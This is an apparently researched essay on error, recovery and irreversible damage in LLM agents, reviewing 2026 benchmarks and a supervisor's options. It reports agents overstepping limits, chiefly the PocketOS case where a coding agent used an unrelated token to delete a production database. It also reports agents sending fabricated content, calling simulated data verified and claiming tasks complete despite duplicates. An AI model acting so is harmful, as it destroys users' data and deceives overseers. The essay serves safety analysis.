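BudgetMix may lead partly because the agents with standard training had never faced a short limit before the test. A limit on turns also penalises useful checks, not only mistakes. In the database migration, an agent could save a turn by not comparing the delivery addresses.

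A developer can instead reward each step directly if they can score it reliably. On FrozenLake, rewards based on the exact value of each move largely removed the weakness under short limits. BFCL has no such exact values, and using GPT-5.6 Sol to judge each action did not work consistently.

GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that compares actions taken from the same state, made ordinary steps better than the untrained model's on FrozenLake. It did not do so consistently on DeepCoder-MT, where the same state rarely recurs. The loss of step quality therefore comes from what the training rewards, and reinforcement learning can avoid it.

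### What more errors and more repairs add up to

In terms of the three-state model, Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that training raises the repair rate r and may also raise the error rate q. The evidence for q is weaker because they compared the quality of actions in ordinary states without counting errors, and a slightly worse action is not always an error.

To illustrate the combined effect with invented numbers, suppose that training raises r from 0.10 to 0.25 and q from 0.03 to 0.04, while b, the rate at which errors become permanent, stays at 0.05.

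| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Mean steps to failure | 120 | 170 |
| Errors per 100 steps | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Share of errors repaired | 67% | 83% |

The agent runs longer before failing, even though it makes more errors. Its error rate would have to double to 0.06 for it to fail as early as it did without training. A company that judges the agent by its finished runs would see a clear improvement.

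A supervisor who reads about every error in the log would have 40% more errors to read about. The additional errors also matter where a single step can do permanent damage, as in Zhu and colleagues' examples of financial and database operations, because repair comes too late. If one error in 100 were as serious as deleting the old database, such errors would also become 40% more frequent per step.

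### Larger models and conflicting results

Li and Cai's results for Reinforce++, which also rewards only outcomes, show almost the opposite pattern: q fell and r hardly changed.

Li and Cai counted the errors that each agent made in its own runs, while Zhu and colleagues gave both agents the same errors. When agents make their own errors, the share they repair can stay the same even though they have become better at repairing them, if training removes the easy errors first. For example, if an agent makes 50 easy errors and repairs 20 of them, and makes 50 hard ones and repairs none, its repair rate is 20%. If after training it makes only 20 easy errors and repairs 14 of them, and still makes 50 hard ones and repairs none, its repair rate is still 20%, although the share of easy errors it repairs has risen from 40% to 70%.

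The definition of an error also differed. Li and Cai used a language model to label errors, and it counted only actions that were clearly wrong given what the agent knew at the time. A rough first program would often pass as reasonable exploration under that definition, but it would lower the step score in DeepCoder-MT.

*PivotOPD* (Zhu et al., 2026) shows that an agent can get better at recovering from mistakes without practising recovery. In the test, different versions of an agent started from the same 72 mistakes in ALFWorld, eight times each. The untrained agent completed the task in 8.3% of attempts, and ordinary on-policy distillation from a teacher model raised this to 20.3%. A version of the new method that only taught the agent to prevent mistakes reached 45.8%, and the full method, which adds practice at recovery, reached 72.7%. An agent that gets better at the task in general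 will also recover more often, so the better recovery in this test need not come from a separate skill.

The closest parallel to a rise in both error and recovery rates comes from models answering single questions. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) compared thinking models with ordinary ones of similar size, mostly between 3 and 9 billion parameters. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, thinking models made logical errors in 51.1% of their answers and ordinary models in 41.4%. But when their reasoning contained a failure of any kind, thinking models reached the right answer 16.8% of the time and ordinary models 6.3%.

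The difference between thinking models and ordinary models depended on the task. On the visual maths test MathVista, thinking models made fewer errors, and both recovered from errors about equally often. On the logic test LogiQA2, ordinary models recovered more often and scored higher overall.

Models may also learn to correct themselves from examples, without reinforcement learning. Nyandwi and colleagues examined two versions of the model OLMo-3 that had so far learned only from examples. The version whose examples contained long reasoning corrected itself in 34.5% of its answers, and the other did so in 1.0%. Some of what distinguishes thinking models, perhaps including their resistance to self-conditioning, may therefore come from copying examples of self-correction.

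It is unclear how much of this applies to the strongest current agents, because Zhu and colleagues' matched-state tests used a 4-billion-parameter model and their longest task allowed only 70 turns. They did also find the dependence on turns in two 8-billion-parameter models from other families and on Terminal-Bench, which is closer to real work. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports that training improved a 7-billion-parameter search agent mainly in how it used the information it found, and less in what it searched for. This fits the idea that runs can improve without better individual actions, but it comes from another small model.

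Model size could change the balance between avoiding errors and repairing them. On MathVista, Nyandwi and colleagues' smallest models, with 2 billion parameters, were 30 points more accurate in answers where they corrected themselves than in answers where they didn't. At 32 billion parameters, the difference was only 5.9 points. Larger models may gain less from correcting themselves on a test that is easier for them, though people also give them harder work.

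A pass-or-fail reward should have the same effect on agents of any size. But the developers of a larger agent may also have rewarded short runs or careful steps, and a company that buys the agent usually doesn't know whether they did.

The company can run the comparison itself when a new version of its agent arrives. It would save copies of its test system just after known mistakes, then run the old and new versions from each copy several times, as in *PivotOPD*. It should also start some runs from ordinary states, because runs that start only after mistakes cannot show whether the new version makes more of them.

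## Errors the agent does not notice

An agent has to notice an error before it can try to fix it. Some errors produce a message, as the failed date import in the migration did, but the swapped addresses at step 80 produced none. They were a latent error, which has no visible sign until many steps later.

Most of the evidence that reinforcement learning improves repair comes from visible errors, such as the failed tests in DeepCoder-MT and the error messages in Fission-GRPO. That evidence doesn't show whether training helps an agent that gets no such signal.

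### Taking over a run that has already gone wrong

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Recovery*, tested whether agents notice errors already present in their own work. The agents operate a simulated office worker's computer, with up to 17 applications for things like email, banking and shopping. Hu and colleagues joined short tasks into long ones, so that the result of one task becomes an input to the next. They built the test as follows:

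1. Six agents attempt the tasks, and the researchers collect 619 failed runs.
2. They compare each run with a record of the correct value at every step and find the root cause. This is the earliest action that the agent never undid and without which it could still have finished the task.
3. Experts repair any unrelated earlier mistakes, so that each case contains a single error.
4. The system replays the run to a point 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps after the root cause. This gives 2,250 erroneous states, which human annotators check.
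5. The agent that made the error takes over with its own history and up to 100 further steps. Nobody tells it that anything is wrong.

A language model then reads the agent's first few passages of reasoning and judges whether the agent has noticed a problem in the earlier work. The ranges in the table cover the six takeover points, and a task counts as completed if at least one of three attempts succeeds. The last column gives results on the original short tasks, started from a clean state.

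| Agent | Erroneous states | Notices the error | Completes the task | Completes short tasks from a clean start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 69 | 16.2–32.3% | 18.9–25.5% | 85.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 139 | 18.8–44.0% | 0–7.7% | 68.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 175 | 7.8–18.5% | 7.4–23.1% | 66.9% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 613 | 21.8–32.7% | 2.3–6.4% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 571 | 14.3–25.8% | 0–1.2% | 9.2% |
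| OpenCUA-72B | 683 | 14.1–26.1% | 0–0.9% | 5.1% |

At any takeover point, no agent noticed more than 44.0% of the errors or completed more than 25.5% of the tasks. Agents that completed more tasks did not always notice more of their own errors. Kimi-K3 completed 66.9% of the short tasks but noticed at most 18.5% of the errors in its own failures, while OpenCUA-72B completed 5.1% and noticed up to 26.1%.

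The drop from the last column to the one before it exaggerates the harm done by an inherited error, because the long tasks are harder than the short ones and the erroneous states come only from tasks the agent had already failed. The strongest agents also failed so rarely that their results rest on few cases. GPT 5.5 has fewer than 12 states per takeover point on average, so differences between its takeover points could easily be due to chance.

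The median delay between the root cause and the first explicit sign of trouble was 17 steps, and in 60% of the failures where annotators could identify a first sign, it came at the last step. A long delay gives an error time to become permanent. If an unrepaired error has a 5% chance of becoming permanent at each step, as in the earlier three-state model, then 58% of errors that stay hidden for 17 steps will become permanent before any sign appears.

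Errors of planning or perception made up 57.3% of the root causes, while slips in execution, such as clicking the wrong button, made up 19.1%. EvoCUA-32B counted ten award categories as nine and ordered nine trophies. GPT 5.5 summarised a project document it had never opened and emailed the invented plan and deadline to a colleague. The shop accepted the order and the mail program sent the message, just as they would have if the contents had been correct.

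Noticing an error helped only a little. Averaged over the six agents, 15.6% of runs succeeded when the agent recognised the problem and 12.2% when it did not. Agents often noticed an error but left the faulty data in place, or corrected it in one application and not in the others. Some agents could succeed without noticing anything, because about one in eight root causes was running out of steps, and the takeover gave them 100 more.

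These success rates may be unreliable. One agent's rates, 34.7% and 31.1%, are higher than any of the three-attempt results, which is impossible if both sets of results follow the paper's definitions. Still, the gap between aware and unaware runs is small and in the same direction for all six agents.

### Evidence that nobody uses

An agent can also miss an error when the evidence of it is visible. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. No error message appeared, although the names on the screen showed what had happened.

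Their study of 95 failed runs suggests that this is common. In each run, several language-model agents divided up a task, usually a research question or a programming job. In the 88 runs where they could measure the position, the error that led to failure occurred a median of 18% of the way through. In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something in the log contradicted the error before the run ended. In 88% of those 68 runs, no agent acted on the contradiction.

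Usually no agent mentioned the contrary evidence, but in 19 runs one acknowledged it and carried on. For example, an agent responsible for checking results noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. In other runs the system detected that it was going in circles and made a new plan, but the plan still relied on the false belief that had caused the loop, so the loop came back in another form.

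Claude, a language model, did all the annotation, and Wang and colleagues report no measure of how far human annotators would agree with it. Claude also had the information that every run had failed, which may have made the contrary evidence look more obvious than it was during the run. In 59% of the 88 runs that had independent human labels of the decisive mistake, Claude placed the start of the error within one step of the human label. That comparison supports the finding that errors enter early, but it doesn't test the 72% or 88% figures.

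Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, had people mark the first mistake in 2,518 runs, including successful ones, and used language models to judge whether the agent later acknowledged it. In 38.5% of the runs with a mistake, the agent never acknowledged it. When it did, it was usually reacting to an error message. If nothing was visibly broken, agents caught their first mistake in only about one run in seven. Rahman and colleagues call these self-detection findings directional because they come from smaller samples than their other results.

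Feedback from the environment can help agents succeed even when they don't notice their mistakes. On software repair tasks, agents failed to notice 76% of their mistakes through their own reasoning, yet they solved 72% of the tasks. A failing test shows an agent that its program is wrong even if the agent doesn't know which earlier decision caused the failure, and the agent can keep changing the code until the test passes. On command-line tasks, agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of the tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute the low success rate to poorer feedback, which leaves agents unable to confirm a fix, though the command-line tasks may also have been harder.

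Feedback can also come too late. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) timed the stages of 1,184 failed command-line runs, with human annotators making the final decision on every label. The median step was 7 for the decisive error, about 12 for the point after which the agent never got back on course, and about 16 for the first visible sign of the error.

Zhao and colleagues call the second point unrecoverable only because no recovery followed, so a competent person who stepped in at step 16 might still have saved many of these runs. But someone who waits for a visible sign of the mistake will often step in after the agent has built several more steps on it.

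Some agents may fail to repair an error because they press on, even when they could have fixed it. Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, pushed computer-use agents off course and observed whether they restored the earlier state. The agents rarely tried without being told to, and EvoCUA-32B succeeded less than 1% of the time on average. When the researchers told the agents to go back and showed them the state to restore, the success rate rose by an average of 17.86 percentage points.

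The agents therefore had some ability to undo errors but did not use it. It is unclear how much of the gap comes from a failure to notice errors, because the instruction told the agents both that something was wrong and what the right state looked like. An agent also gets no credit on the test if it solves the problem by a different route without going back.

Bang and colleagues had to deal with latent errors in their own measurements, because two screens can look identical while a hidden settings file differs. They replayed the rest of the original successful run from the restored state to check whether it still completed the task. A supervisor who looks only at the agent's screen would miss the same differences.

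### Training an agent to notice

Hu and colleagues also produced training examples in which an agent finds an earlier error by itself. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B continued from erroneous states with the help of a hint. The first hint named only the faulty step. If eight attempts failed, a second hint added the evidence that contradicted the error, and a third listed the affected data. If all these attempts failed, a stronger model took over. The researchers kept the first continuation that completed the task and deleted the hint.

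They then fine-tuned the same model to produce the successful continuation when given only the task and the faulty history. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on the same amount of text from successful runs of the same tasks. The first three columns of results are averages over the takeover points, using the untrained model's failures.

| Training examples | Notices the error | Share of task requirements met | Completes the task | Completes short tasks from a clean start |
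|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 5.0% | 0.2% | 9.2% |
| Successful runs | 23.6% | 10.7% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| Recoveries | 35.2% | 16.1% | 1.9% | 24.5% |

Most of the improvement in noticing errors came from the recovery examples, since ordinary practice on the same tasks added only 3.7 points. But the trained model still missed about two thirds of the errors and hardly ever completed a task after inheriting an error.

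It did better on other agents' failures when it took over early. When it started directly after Kimi-K3's errors, it completed 16.6% of the tasks, compared with 11.6% for Kimi-K3 itself. When it started 15 or more steps after the error, it had no advantage.

Every state in the test contains an error, so an agent that always suspected its earlier work would get a perfect score for noticing. The test therefore cannot count false alarms, which would waste time and could lead the agent to "correct" data that was right. The trained model did complete more tasks from a clean start, which would be unlikely if it constantly damaged its own correct work, but nobody measured how often it raised false alarms.

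This training used imitation, so it doesn't show what reinforcement learning would do. A reward at the end of the task would teach an agent to look for latent errors only if the final check catches them.

### Why failed runs make agents look blind

Studies of failed runs overstate how often agents miss their errors, because an agent that repairs its error often succeeds, which removes the run from the sample. Suppose that each of 1,000 runs contains one error, and that a run succeeds if the agent repairs the error and fails otherwise. The agent repairs 90% of the 800 visible errors and 10% of the 200 latent ones. The 740 runs with repaired errors succeed, so the failed runs contain 80 visible errors and 180 latent ones. A researcher who looked only at the failed runs would conclude that 69% of errors are latent, when the true figure is 20%.

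The effect is strong in both studies that use only failed runs. Hu and colleagues define a root cause as an action the agent never undid, so their median delay of 17 steps describes only unrepaired errors. Each agent in their test also faces errors it has already failed to fix once. Wang and colleagues found that no agent response fully removed the error, but one that did would probably have saved the run and kept it out of their sample.

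In *When to Intervene?*, which includes errors from successful runs, agents repaired 54.8% of their errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks. When an agent visibly recognised an error before repairing it, it typically did so about one step after making the error. This figure has the opposite bias, because it excludes every error that the agent never repaired. The one-step and 17-step delays therefore describe different groups of errors, and neither is the delay for a typical error.

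Measuring repair rates separately for visible and latent errors would settle the question. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) models one repair rate for syntactic errors, such as malformed calls that the software rejects, and another for semantic errors, where a call runs normally but returns a wrong result. The paper's experiment could not measure either rate.

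In the experiment, an agent makes a chain of up to eight tool calls. Each tool turns one number into another using a formula the agent cannot see, and the agent must choose the next tool based on whether the current number is odd or even. The scoring program compares every call with a single correct sequence. After choosing a wrong tool, the agent has a wrong number and no way to work out the right one. It returned to the correct sequence in 0 of 580 chances, but an agent that was excellent at repair would also have scored zero, because it could return only by a lucky guess, with odds of about one in 100,000.

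All 389 mistakes that the models made with a clean history were choices of the wrong tool, so there were no syntactic errors to compare. Noorain and colleagues then rescored the calls by whether the agent applied the rule correctly to the number it actually had. Under this scoring, a wrong number earlier in the chain lowered accuracy by 15% in one model and 32% in another, compared with 100% for both under the original scoring. The new score measures how well an agent works from a wrong value, but not whether it would ever discover that the value was wrong. Like the original scoring, many benchmarks for tool use compare calls with a fixed answer, so a low repair rate on one of them may be weak evidence about the agent.

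### What remains for the supervisor

A supervisor deals with the errors the agent does not repair, so the bias in studies of failed runs matters less to her. The same 1,000 errors can show how training changes her work, if we assume that before training the agent repaired only half of the visible ones and 10% of the latent ones.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Visible errors left | 400 | 80 |
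| Latent errors left | 180 | 180 |
| Latent share of what is left | 31% | 69% |

The agent now leaves 55% fewer errors, and error messages that need a person have fallen by 80%. The number of latent errors hasn't changed, and nothing alerts the supervisor to them. If she reviews fewer finished runs because error messages have dropped, she will miss more latent errors than before. Even if training doubled the agent's repair rate for latent errors, 160 of the 180 would remain.

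Looking at how a run ended won't help a reviewer much. Rahman and colleagues found that 84.1% of failed software and command-line runs finished on a step that was correct by itself. To find the mistake, the reviewer would have to go through the earlier steps, and a run can have hundreds.

Language models cannot yet dependably replace that reading. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in failed runs, and the best result was 26.8% on software tasks and 32.3% on command-line tasks. The models were better at telling whether a run had failed, but they made different kinds of errors. On software tasks, GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of failed runs, but about two in five of its flags were false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only 32% of failed runs.

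Newer or specialised models may do better. Rahman and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on their human labels and used it to choose the best of several attempts at each task. This raised the success rate on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 to 90.2%, compared with 84.3% when the much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro chose.

The results on software tasks suggest an approach that takes less work, which is to make latent errors visible. In the migration, the company could add a script that compares a sample of delivery addresses in the two databases after every batch. The mix-up at step 80 would then have produced an error message at step 81, long before the deletion. The supervisor has to write such a check only once, whereas she has to read logs on every run. However, the check finds only the kinds of error that someone thought to test for.

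## Irreversible actions and repairs that cause damage

A script that compares addresses can save the migration only until the agent deletes the old database at step 150.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which tests how agents cope with faults in the services they use, divides the effects of actions into reversible, compensatable and irreversible. A change to a file is reversible if the agent can restore an earlier version. A mistaken charge is compensatable because the agent can refund it, although the customer has still been without the money for a few days. Sending an email is irreversible once somebody has read it.

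However good an agent gets at repair, its rate of unrepaired mistakes can't fall below the rate at which it makes mistakes that nobody can undo. The recoverability μ already assumes the best available repair. Some irreversible mistakes do almost no harm, such as sending a newsletter twice.

### Share and frequency

The share of failures that are severe is easy to confuse with the number of severe failures per run or per month. Repairing ordinary errors raises the share, because fewer other failures remain, but it need not change how often severe failures occur.

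The table uses the earlier example of the invented company whose agent learns to get past most error messages, with an added column for what might happen next.

| | 100 migrations a month, before | 100 migrations a month, after | 300 migrations a month, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halted at an error message | 25 | 5 | 15 |
| Lost records | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Share of failures that lost records | 17% | 50% | 50% |
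| Losses per 100 migrations | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each migration is as likely to lose records as before, even though the share of failures that lose records rose from 17% to 50%. But if the company gives the agent three times as many migrations, it will again see 30 failures a month, and 15 of them will lose records instead of 5.

The failure rate is also a poor guide to the damage. Suppose that a halted migration adds an hour of work and lost records add 200 hours. From the first column to the second, failures fall by two thirds, but the added work falls by only 2%, from 1,025 hours to 1,005.

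Irreversible damage can also become more frequent per run, because an agent that repairs more errors keeps running and reaches a greater number of dangerous actions, as in the three-state model. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that training can make single steps slightly worse, which would raise the frequency further.

Other fields set safety targets as frequencies. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) treats limits on the worst harm as a separate part of reliability and cites the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. An aircraft maker that eliminated only the minor faults would raise the share of catastrophic ones to 100% but be no closer to that target.

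### The PocketOS deletion

Repair can also cause severe failures. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental businesses use for reservations and payments. The founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gave this account on X the next day:

1. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it met a credential mismatch.
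2. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data.
3. To do that it needed an access token, and it found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed deletions.
4. It sent a single command. Railway's API, the interface for programs, deleted the volume at once without asking for confirmation.

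The deletion took nine seconds. The volume held both the live data and its backups. Aquino (2026) reports in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* that the volume had the same name in the staging and live environments.

On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars, and the rental businesses had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

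Railway later recovered the data, "apparently in full", according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes Railway's chief executive as saying that his team restored it within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the company keeps separate off-site backups in case of disaster. The agent and Crane could not have undone the deletion themselves, and the loss would have been permanent if Railway had not kept backups that Crane did not know about.

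The credential mismatch was harmless by itself. An agent that couldn't repair anything would have stopped there, and Crane would have lost a few minutes. This agent instead destroyed data to get past the obstacle, like the agent that deletes the old database to free disk space.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. A model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of what produced the command. But the agent also quoted an instruction never to run destructive commands on the code repository unless the user asked for them, which shows that written rules were not enough to prevent the deletion.

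Crane blames Cursor and Railway. Abdelwahab, who works for Railway, stresses that agents tend to keep going after a mistake where a person would stop and ask for help. Both have an interest in where the blame falls, but they agree on the sequence of events. They disagree mainly about access. Crane writes that every Railway token gave full control, while Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed but the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious.

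With the invented figures above, an agent's repairs save work only if they destroy records less than once for every 200 halted runs they prevent. Many training set-ups give an agent little reason to be that careful. A halted run gets little or no reward, and in a simulator like BENCH2ROBUST's, a call that returns an error never changes anything.

Similar accidents have continued. In September, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

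### When a confirmation goes missing

Retrying is the simplest repair, but it can also cause damage. A timeout looks the same whether the request or only its confirmation was lost, so an agent may repeat a payment that has already gone through.

Sah and colleagues measured how often agents duplicate an action when its confirmation is lost. They ran each task twice from the same starting conditions, once undisturbed and once with a lost confirmation, and recorded every effect on the outside services. Two small Llama models completed 84% of the undisturbed runs. Under a policy of repeating failed calls up to three times, 53% of the disturbed runs produced a duplicate effect. Newer models did little or no better under this policy, with duplicates in 66% of runs for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 51% for GLM-5.2.

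The services account for much of the 53%. In five of the 12 workflows, nothing blocked a repeated request, and every run of the Llama models produced a duplicate. In a database migration, no run produced one, because the database blocked repeated changes.

The timing of the fault also matters. Sah and colleagues tested Gemini and GLM on four workflows of several linked changes and interrupted the workflows at different points. The table shows the share of runs that recovered, counting only runs where the agent also completed the workflow without an interruption.

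| Response to the fault | Fault before any change | Fault halfway through | Fault after the change, confirmation lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the call | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Check whether the change happened, then repeat if needed | 77% | 26% | 75% |

Repeating a call is safe if it has not yet changed anything. When a call was interrupted halfway through a change, repeating it never worked and left duplicates in 82.5% of runs. Checking before repeating the call helped in only one of these workflows, a cloud deployment where the agent could see that the new service was already running and continue from there. In another, the interrupted command left a lock file that blocked every further attempt and that the agent could not clear.

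*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) leaves the decision to retry to the model. Its test, LIMBO, has six simulated services, and the instructions ask for every action to happen exactly once. After a lost confirmation, six frontier models duplicated a write (any request that changes something) in only 0.5% of episodes, because they checked the service's records before trying again. When Li added software that retried failed calls before the model saw the error, duplicates across all the faults tested rose to 50%. This is close to UndoBench's 53%, which suggests that UndoBench's high figures come more from blind retrying than from poor judgement by the models.

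Looking first fails when the request is merely slow. In LIMBO's late-commit fault, the agent gets a timeout while its request is still on its way, and the service carries the request out 90 seconds later. The same frontier models duplicated the write in 56% of these episodes. Li proves that no amount of checking can remove the problem:

1. In one world the request is lost for good. In another it will arrive later than the agent is willing to wait.
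2. Until it arrives, every check gives the same result in both worlds, namely that nothing has happened.
3. An agent that always finishes the task in the first world has to send the request again at some point.
4. It has seen exactly the same things in the second world, so it sends the request again there too, and both requests go through.

Waiting solves the problem if the longest possible delay is short and known. When Li let delays range from 40 seconds to two hours, a policy of waiting an hour before checking still produced duplicates in 16% of episodes and took 50 minutes on average.

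Agents that never sent the request again almost always avoided a duplicate. When agents had no way to check whether a write had gone through, they asked a person for help in 87% of episodes and duplicated 13% of writes, compared with about 30% of ordinary writes that they could check. The check misled agents because it could not show requests still in transit.

The highest rate, 74%, came from a fault in which the network delivers one request twice. Because the agent sees a normal success message, the damage does not come from an attempted repair, and being more careful afterward cannot prevent it.

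Li found no sign that agents take more care when the stakes are higher. After an ambiguous fault, they repeated a write without checking first in 9.6% of episodes when it was irreversible, such as an email, and in 6.3% when it was reversible, a difference that could be due to chance. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, so a supervisor who reads only the final report would miss nearly all of these duplicates.

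### Making actions reversible

A company can lower the minimum rate of severe failures by changing the systems an agent works with. The most thorough method for the agent's own files is to save checkpoints. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's text history and working files together at every decision. When the agent is stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what went wrong. The system restores the files and history, adds the note, and the agent continues.

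On 82 engineering tasks, GPT-5.4's success rate was 62.2% when it never went back to an earlier state, and 87.8% when it could go back with its history and files restored and notes to work from. Restoring the history without the files lowered the rate to 43.9%, probably because the two no longer matched. Leaving out the notes gave 51.2%, also lower than never going back.

One task shows why an agent sometimes can't repair damage without returning to an earlier state. The agent had to keep six deliberately malformed test files unchanged, but it overwrote them by running a program with the wrong setting. Without checkpoints, the agent later made replacements that triggered the same errors, but their contents differed from the originals, so it failed the task. With checkpoints, it returned to the state just before the program ran, kept its earlier work and passed every check.

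A checkpoint is useful only if something prompts the agent to return to it. In these tests, a checking program reported the first unmet requirement after every submission, but nothing would have reported the swapped addresses. The cause of the error may also come from before the checkpoint. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or a rule for when to stop, and the restored agent would have repeated it.

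Checkpoints also don't restore the state of outside services. If the agent charges a customer at step 50 and goes back to step 40, the charge stands, but it is no longer in the restored history. The agent may then charge the customer again unless the charge is recorded in the note.

**Unique keys** prevent that kind of duplicate. The agent attaches a key to each write, and the service carries out only one write per key. A second request with the same key returns the first result, whether the original was lost, slow or delivered twice. When Li let every write in LIMBO accept a key, agents attached one in 98% of episodes, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. In UndoBench, recovery after a lost confirmation rose from 33% when only some services supported keys to 97% when all did.

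The remaining duplicates in LIMBO came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key when they tried again. If software calculates the key from the text of the request, a language model may word the second request differently and so get a different key, as Wang and colleagues point out. With the same method, if a customer really has ordered the same item twice, the two identical requests get the same key and the service ignores the second. A key for each call also doesn't help when a change that requires several calls stops halfway. Recovery in such cases stayed at zero in UndoBench.

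**Delayed deletion** makes a deletion reversible for a limited time, but only if it covers every way to delete. Railway's website already held deleted volumes for 48 hours, but the PocketOS agent used the API, which had no delay. Eleven days earlier, another customer had lost a volume, and an employee explained in *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent. Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that the API now waits 48 hours too.

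Delaying deletion also fails if nobody notices the loss in time, and 48 hours would be too short for an error like the swapped addresses, which surfaced after weeks. Overwriting a file or a column destroys data without deleting anything, so the delay may never apply. At step 150 of the migration, a delayed deletion would not free any disk space, so the agent's next command would fail again, and it might look for something else to delete.

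Narrow permissions prevent an action instead of undoing it. The migration agent only needs to read the old database, and with read-only access it could not have deleted that database. At PocketOS, a token restricted to the staging environment would not have worked on the live volume. Railway's documentation also describes a command for deleting files that does not run when an AI agent calls it.

Permissions cannot block mistakes in work the agent has to do. An agent copying records needs write access to the new database, and with that access it can accidentally swap two columns. A capable agent may also find a way around its permissions. Trying a different tool when the first one fails is a useful recovery skill, and the PocketOS agent did roughly that when it searched for a token. Restricting the agent's own access achieves little if it can read a file containing a more powerful token.

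None of these measures can recall a sent message. Keys prevent a second copy, but a message with the wrong price still goes out once. A company could have a person approve important messages, or hold outgoing messages for ten minutes, which helps only if somebody spots the mistake in that time.

### Do more capable agents do less damage?

LIMBO gives the clearest comparison between stronger and weaker models. The table shows how often four models duplicated a write under each fault. The first column combines lost confirmations, misleading error messages and half-finished batches, all of which an agent can resolve by checking.

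| Model | Faults that a check can resolve | Request still on its way | Request delivered twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21% | 71% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14% | 59% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 68% | 74% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 25% | 74% |

Stronger models almost eliminated the duplicates that care can prevent. GPT-6 Astra also handled slow requests much better than the other models, but no model did better with requests delivered twice. If the three kinds of fault were equally common, double deliveries would cause 45% of GPT-5.4 mini's duplicates and 75% of GPT-6 Astra's, even though the two models produce duplicates from double deliveries at practically the same rate. Unavoidable failures make up a larger share for more capable models here because the other failures become rarer.

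These results depended partly on the instruction to act exactly once. Without it, duplicates on faults that a check can resolve rose from 29% to 51% for weaker models and from 4% to 7% for frontier models. Stronger models therefore depend less on the instruction.

Duplicated writes are usually minor, and there is no comparable evidence on destroyed data. None of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied caused damage outside the agent's own environment. News reports show that severe accidents happen with strong models, since Claude Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's flagship when it deleted PocketOS's database. However, the reports do not include the number of runs that went well. Stronger agents also get longer tasks and wider access, so accidents could become more common even if each action becomes safer.

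A company would have difficulty measuring how often its agent destroys data. To be 95% confident that this happens in fewer than one run in 1,000, it would need about 3,000 runs in a row without a loss. A hundred runs are enough to notice that ordinary failures have fallen from 30% to 10%, so the company will see that improvement long before it knows whether data loss has also become rarer.

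## When to step in and when to wait

A supervisor who sees an error message doesn't know whether the agent is about to fix the error. If she steps in, she may spend ten minutes on something the agent would have fixed in two steps. If she waits, the error may spread, or the agent may delete something to get past it.

*When to Intervene?* measured how often waiting works. Its dataset, ReInBench, contains 1,259 runs and 1,403 errors. The repair rates given earlier were 54.8% on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks. The median repair took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, and the slowest took 78 and 48. When agents visibly recognised a desktop error and then repaired it, they finished within two steps of recognising it 73.3% of the time.

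| Model | Errors per run | Share repaired | Unrepaired errors per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (desktop) | 1.93 | 45.6% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (desktop) | 1.01 | 65.9% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5 (desktop) | 0.79 | 60.9% | 0.31 |
| GPT-5 (web) | 0.74 | 32.8% | 0.49 |

None of these models is current, so the rates are weak evidence about today's agents, but the comparison between the two Claude models is still useful. Sonnet 4.5 left a third as many unrepaired errors per run as the other Claude model, mostly because it made fewer errors and partly because it repaired a larger share of them. The gap in repair rate was almost the same on tasks where all three desktop models made errors, so easier tasks don't explain it.

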